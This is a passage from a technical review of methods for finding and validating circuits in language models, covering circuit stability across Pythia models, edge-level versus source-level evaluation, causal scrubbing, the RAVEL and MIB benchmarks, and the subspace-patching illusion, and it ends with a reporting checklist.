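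The study used four bands and a control condition that mixed them. For each of the five conditions, the researchers drew three independent datasets and ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The smallest model copied the right word 30% to 67% of the time, and the others did so at least 92.9% of the time.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy of circuit, own band | Accuracy of circuit, other bands |
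|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable in every model but small compared with the variation within a band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three circuits from one band. Even so, a circuit from one sample did about as well on another sample's prompts as on its own, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017 across the models. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialisation" for circuits that differ in their edges without a matching difference in function.

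They also looked for a core of edges shared across conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Including every edge found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundant routes would produce this pattern, because an edge that is one of several alternatives will be missing from some circuits even if the model regularly uses it.

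In another test, they added edges from one band's circuit to the core found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the same band and by 73.3 on the others, or 97% as much. Across the models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. They describe the added edges as unique to one band, but they also report that such edges add almost nothing, and in every model the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit. The test therefore probably added all of a circuit's remaining edges, so it confirms that whole circuits transfer but provides little evidence about the unique edges.

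Circuits found on rare words work better on common words than the reverse, so the circuits are not fully interchangeable. Averaging over bands hides this difference. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

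They also patched the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time in both cases. But these patches worked best in late layers, where the stream already holds the answer. The results show that these models represent answers in the same form across bands, but earlier layers could still have computed them differently.

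### Could the test have found a real difference?

To check that a transfer test can fail, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that start with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model has to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it has to ignore the prompt and give an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads disrupted copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse.

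In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, against 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. They were only 57.7% accurate on each other's prompts, where guessing would give 50% because the test compares only the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect two fully separate mechanisms. We don't yet know whether it can detect two that share most of their components, as might happen in a pretrained model.

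The test could also miss small differences. Depending on the model, an own-band advantage must be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The copying circuits did have an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think it comes from using corrupted activations as replacements, because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. But zeroing left the three largest models almost unable to do the task, so there was hardly any accuracy left to compare. With average activations, the advantage in those models rose to 4.8 to 6.9 points but was no longer statistically significant, so a small real advantage remains possible.

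The results for subject-verb agreement were similar. The prompts placed a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, and the three main bands differed in how common the nouns were. Circuits were 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate on their own band, but after correction for multiple tests the advantage was significant only in Pythia-410M. Edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger this time, and in four of the five models they transferred worse to common words than circuits for common words did to rarer ones.

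### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

All these accuracies depend on testing exactly the edges in the circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only those edges carry clean activations, and every other edge carries corrupted ones. Source-level evaluation is more lenient, because all the edges leaving a component stay clean if at least one of them is in the circuit.

Suppose a head has 50 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one of them. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, so a second circuit that includes a different edge from the same head gets the same score. The score therefore can't be used to check whether either edge is correct.

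Source-level evaluation can give much higher accuracy than edge-level evaluation. In Pythia-1.4B, the core of edges found in all five conditions was about 12% accurate when evaluated at edge level. Keeping all outgoing edges of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, to about 97%. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points. These figures are for an incomplete core, so they don't mean that published circuits are overrated by as much. Source-level evaluation is still a reasonable way to test claims about which heads matter, but claims about the connections between them need edge-level evaluation.

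### Why some circuits still fail to transfer

The copying circuits transfer well, but circuits for some variants of IOI and entity binding fail on each other's prompts. One reason is that the studies varied their prompts in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in a fixed sentence frame and kept the positions and kind of corruption the same. Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the order of names or the position of the object in question. The same procedure can copy a common or a rare word, but a sentence with three people may require a step that a sentence with two does not.

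Rai and colleagues also measured success differently, using a faithfulness score that reflects a partial loss of the model's preference even when accuracy doesn't. They compared two circuits on the same prompts, which reveals one-way failures. By that standard, some of the Pythia-1.4B circuits for common words might fail on rare ones.

In both studies, the amount of overlap between circuits did not reliably show whether they would transfer. In Rai and colleagues' tests, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for variants whose circuits transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. The copying circuits of Pythia-1.4B overlapped less than any of these medians and still did nearly as well on other bands on average. Overlap is more informative when a single property changes gradually. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.60–0.76 for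 objects in neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth, and transfer weakened too.

A researcher who suspects that two kinds of prompt use different mechanisms therefore needs several circuits for each kind, found from independent samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend finding at least three, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. The overlap between circuits of the same kind is then a baseline for the overlap between kinds. This baseline also applies to agreement templates whose circuits share almost no edges. The decisive comparison is how each circuit performs, edge by edge, on the other kind's prompts. If the corruption was the same for both kinds, and the circuit falls short on those prompts by clearly more than circuits from repeated samples differ, the two kinds probably use different mechanisms.

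## Testing whether the components found carry the intended factor

Narrow pairs are good for finding components, but the resulting circuit still has to be confirmed. Suppose a researcher finds an IOI circuit with pairs that change only S2, then tests it by replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from the same corrupted prompts. Those activations still carry the information that a name should come next and that the candidates are John and Mary, so the circuit can score well even if it contains no component that computes this information.

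To confirm a circuit, researchers should use replacement activations from a wide set of prompts that varies every factor the circuit is supposed to handle. Other factors can stay fixed, depending on the claim being tested. For example, the next word can be a name in every replacement prompt if the circuit is meant to explain only the choice between two names, but some prompts must continue with something other than a name if the circuit is meant to produce the name on its own.

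### Widening the replacement prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits and found that the choice of replacement prompts made a large difference. The circuits were for IOI, continuing a range of years, and predicting the next parameter name in Python documentation. During the tests, activations outside the circuit came from corrupted prompts. One version of the test matched these to the clean prompts as the original studies had, so the two prompts in an IOI pair shared a place and object. In the other version, any clean prompt could be paired with any corrupted prompt for the same task. The table gives the average KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, where 0 means identical probabilities.

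| Circuit | Matched prompts | Freely combined prompts |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| Python parameters | 1.38 | 3.91 |
| Range of years | 0.08 | 2.09 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation of IOI gives no role to places or objects, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that changing them shouldn't matter. But KL divergence measures differences across the whole output, not only between two names. In the worst case, the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the corrupted one was "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them", which naturally completes the corrupted sentence. "Them" was the circuit's top answer in eight of the ten worst cases. Much of the divergence may therefore come from components that affect whether the output is a name or a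 pronoun, which the logit difference between two names can't measure.

The matched prompts provide clearer evidence against the circuit. In the worst cases, it output the subject or a name from the corrupted prompt with high confidence, so it failed at the choice it was supposed to explain. The average does not reveal these failures, the worst of which was more than 15 standard deviations above it.

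Many of the IOI failures with freely combined prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, and report further evidence for this. But only six of the ten worst cases fit that pattern, and the other four involve a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so gender could be the cause instead. The four cases with a kiss also share one clean sentence, so they are weaker evidence than four different sentences would be. A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing only the object, and then only the gender of the names.

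The other two circuits failed in more obvious ways. Seven of the ten worst Python cases used the same corrupted prompt, and in each the circuit predicted "file", a parameter that appeared in that prompt but not in the clean one. The year circuit did worst when the clean prompt had a year late in the century, such as 1694, and the corrupted prompt had a year ending in 01. Even so, its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

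Finding rare failures takes many pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a researcher needs 1,049 independent pairs to be 95% sure that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile.

### Statistical tests of whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

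- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's score should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing a random edge that the researchers had added.

They applied the tests to the same three circuits, to an induction circuit (which continues a repeated sequence), and to two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand.

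| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python parameters | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Range of years | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. It counts how often the circuit outscores the full model and ignores the margin, so a circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 lower than the model's on every prompt would fail. A pass is limited evidence, since it means only that the test found no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss one.

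The failures of minimality matter more in practice. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the years circuit, and about a fifth from the IOI circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Even so, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they contain edges that matter.

They also found that removing a circuit can be a misleading test. Replacing the activations of the IOI circuit or the circuit for years with activations from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing every activation in the model. Replacing everything gives the ordinary corrupted run, whereas replacing only the circuit leaves a mixture of two runs. This pattern did not appear when they replaced activations with zeros.

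### Four tests of what a component carries

A circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour even if the researcher is wrong about what its components carry. Suppose patching one head from "The keys" into "The key" moves the model's preference from "is" towards "are", and the researcher concludes that the head carries the number of the subject. The head might instead carry the noun itself, the ending "-s", or the number of the nearest noun, which here is also the subject. The pairs below test these alternatives.

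| Test | Activation from | Patched into | Expected shift | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New surface, same factor | The coin | The key | none | a shift as large as the one from "The keys" |
| Same factor, other words | These sheep | This sheep | towards "are" | no shift |
| Conflicting factors | The pilots near the boat | The pilot near the boats | towards "are" | a shift towards "is" |
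| Held-out template and words | The senators who the guard admired | The senator who the guard admired | towards "are" | no shift |

The control pair with "coin" checks whether the head carries the noun itself. The correct verb is "is" in both prompts, so the effect has to stay in logits. The researcher should look at individual pairs as well as the average, because a head that carries the noun could favour "is" after some nouns and "are" after others, which would bring the average over many nouns close to zero.

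"Sheep" has no plural ending, so only "this" or "these" shows its number. A head that shifts the verb for "keys" but not for "these sheep" might carry number only when the noun's form shows it, and the claim about the head should then be limited to those cases. A stricter test is to patch the head from "These sheep" into "The key". If the head represents number the same way whatever words express it, this patch should also make "are" more likely.

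With the pilots and boats, the two explanations predict shifts in opposite directions. No shift would be ambiguous, because the head could carry both numbers with effects that cancel out, or carry neither.

The researcher should choose the components, metric and cut-off before looking at any results on the held-out pairs, and apply the same competence filter as before. Failure on the held-out pairs limits the claim to the original templates but doesn't refute it for those templates. In a test of a whole circuit, a small drop in faithfulness means little unless it is larger than the usual variation between samples.

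### Causal scrubbing

Most of these tests change a factor and check that the model's answer changes to match. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead keeps the important factors fixed and changes everything else. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that certain activations can be swapped between prompts without affecting the behaviour, so the method swaps them and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

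In an invented example, the hypothesis is that one head writes its output directly to the logits and carries only the subject's number, and that no other component affects the choice of verb. On "The book on the table", the model favours "is" by 4 logits. The researcher then takes three steps:

1. Replace the head's activation with its value on a random prompt with a singular subject, such as "The king of the islands".
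2. Replace every other component's activation with its value on a random prompt with either kind of subject, such as "The letters from the lawyer".
3. Repeat this with many random prompts and average the logit difference.

If the average stays near 4, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If it falls to 1, either the head carries something else that matters, such as the number of the second noun, or other components contribute. Running the first two steps separately would help show which.

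A vague hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing too easily. If the researcher claims that the head carries everything about the sentence, the test can swap its activation only with one from the same sentence, so that part of the test can't fail. Causal scrubbing therefore works best alongside pairs that change the factor. Redwood Research used it to refine explanations of induction in a small language model and of how another model recognises balanced parentheses.

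### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A patch that transfers the intended factor may also transfer a lot of other information. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests for this, using prompts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, a researcher might claim to have found the part of the activation that represents a city's continent. To test this, they take that part from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" and patch it into runs on prompts about Paris. The patch should change the model's answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from "Europe" to "Asia", but leave its answer to "People in Paris speak" as "French".

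The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the intended attribute changes as predicted. The Iso score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2.

A patch that always transferred every attribute would have a Cause score of 1 and an Iso score of 0, for a final score of 50%. In Llama2-7B, replacing the whole residual stream at the entity's last token scored only about 40%. DAS, which learns a set of directions to swap, scored 56.5% on new entities and 57.3% on new templates. When Huang and colleagues also trained it to leave other attributes unchanged, the scores rose to 60.1% and 65.6%. Training only for the intended change had left directions that also affected other attributes. In one case, patching the directions for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time.

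None of the five methods trained with labels could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. This need not mean the methods failed, because if the model derives a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language, and a correct finding would get a lower Iso score. With the method trained on both goals, the Iso score for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that two attributes are inseparable throughout the model.

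*MIB* uses some of RAVEL's city prompts and adds its own tests. Mueller and colleagues provide fixed counterfactual prompts for every example, separate data for developing and testing methods, and a private test set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data. The new objects are useful because the IOI circuit may behave differently for some objects, such as a necklace.

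Mueller and colleagues test a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and average how far their faithfulness is from 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with activations from counterfactual prompts and 0.28 with average activations, where 0 is best and random edges score 0.75. Mueller and colleagues point out that this advantage is expected because the test also uses counterfactual activations. In a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, average activations did slightly better at identifying the circuit's edges (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect). This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that circuits can score well partly because the search and the test use the same contrast.

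Patching every edge directly was not always the best method. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where EAP-IG scored 0.03. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it takes so much compute. It also tests each edge alone, and the results may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

The multiple-choice questions tested whether a method could separate the position of the right option from its letter. In Gemma-2 2B, DAS produced the expected answer 95% of the time for the letter and 79% for the position, averaged over layers. Replacing the whole activation achieved 62% and 43%. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many separate features, did no better overall than individual neurons.

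### The illusion in patching part of an activation

Patching selected directions is more precise than replacing a whole activation, but it can change the answer even when the model does not normally use those directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the predicted change by activating a dormant pathway.

An invented activation with two coordinates shows how. The first is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do read the second, which favours "are" when negative, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The singular activation is therefore (1, 0) and the plural one (−1, 0). Suppose that the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (−2, 0), and the part of it along the diagonal is (−1, −1).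 Adding this to the singular activation gives

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

The second coordinate is now negative, so the model moves towards "are". Patching the whole activation instead gives (−1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and the answer unchanged. Only the first coordinate carries the subject's number, and it has no effect on the answer, which depends on the second coordinate. Patching along the diagonal therefore gives the false impression that the diagonal carries the number and that the model uses it to choose the verb.

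Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching directions needs additional evidence, not that it is unsuitable for interpretability. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Both sides agree that a dormant pathway can produce the right answer, but disagree on whether finding one is enough to reject an explanation.

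Later work has made the problem easier to test for but has not settled how common it is. Liu and Chen provide known examples of misleading interventions and use them to score detection methods. They also cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that sufficiently flexible mappings can match any network to any algorithm, so a good match is weak evidence unless the researcher restricts the mapping. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses groups of directions that are as independent of each other as possible, instead of those with the largest patching effect. It argues that this avoids the illusion, because the illusion requires directions that depend strongly on each other.

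*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching learned directions with that of patching the whole activation at the same site. Even the IOI direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated had a larger effect than the whole activation. This is a warning sign but not proof of an illusion, since the rest of the activation might carry information that works against the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* also points out that patching a direction never changes the activation by more than the full difference between the two activations. In the invented example, the patched activation has a length of 1, the same as the natural ones, so checking its size would not reveal the illusion.

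### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a set of pairs only if they know how the researcher made and selected them. The entries below are for an invented study of subject-verb agreement.

| Item | Example of what to report | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | number of the subject, with the number of the second noun balanced | which other properties could explain the effects |
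| Edit | first noun changed from singular to plural, with both token lists | whether the tokens line up and what the prompts still share |
| Filters | both prompts need the right verb form; 400 of 500 pairs kept, half with a plural second noun | whether filtering unbalanced the data |
| Direction | noising and denoising, reported separately | whether redundant components could be missing |
| Metric | logit difference between "is" and "are", with the mean gap and raw effects | whether small gaps inflated the scores |
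| Templates | ten for finding the circuit and four held out, with a score for each | whether an average hides a template on which the circuit fails |
| Stability | five circuits from independent samples, with their sizes and how often each edge recurred | which edges depend on the sample |
| Controls | results of all four tests, the worst 1% of pairs, and the source of the replacement activations | whether the components carry the factor on other prompts |

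For a circuit made of edges, the paper should also report whether the test was edge-level or source-level, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this choice can greatly change the measured accuracy. Publishing the prompts, including those the filters removed, would let other researchers run the same circuit on edits that weren't in the original study.
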